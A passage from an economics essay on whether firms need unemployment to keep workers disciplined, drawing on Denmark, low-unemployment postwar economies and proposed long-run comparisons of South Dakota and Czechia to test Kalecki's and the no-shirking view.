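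Denmark produces about as much per hour as the United States, so its workers evidently don't need the prospect of poverty to do a decent job. Danes work several hundred fewer hours a year than Americans, taking some of their country's wealth as free time. But Denmark's system is poor evidence for a basic income, because the government has replaced much of the need to work with a duty to look for work.

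### How much slack is enough?

The record doesn't support the idea that firms need 5% or 10% unemployment. West Germany and Japan prospered with about 1% and Sweden with about 2%, and a good part of that was people between jobs. But all three had help from fast productivity growth, workers in reserve, or unions and devaluations that protected profits. No rich economy has yet gone decades with almost no slack and none of these advantages. The amount of unemployment firms need is probably small, and probably depends mostly on how fast productivity grows and how people settle pay. If AI raised productivity growth to 5% a year and firms still wanted workers, firms could stay profitable in a much tighter labour market than they can now.

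The effect on investment is the least certain. American factory building boomed in 2023, when workers were hard to find, but large public subsidies had encouraged it. Scarce labour can push firms to buy machines, as the cotton planters did after the flood, even while it reduces the profits that pay for them.

Better evidence would come from places with very low unemployment over many years. South Dakota's was around 2% from 2022 to 2025, and Czechia's has been under 3% most of the time since 2017. Researchers could compare profits, investment and output per hour there with those in similar places nearby over at least ten years, counting involuntary part-timers and people outside the labour force as well as the unemployed. They would also need timed records like those Lazear and colleagues had, but from many companies and from places with unemployment between 1% and 3%, where the no-shirking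 condition predicts the sharpest loss of effort. If output per hour dropped steeply there and investment kept shrinking, Kalecki's business leaders would have been right to worry about discipline. If firms instead bought better machines and profits settled at a slightly lower level, that worry would have been greatly exaggerated.
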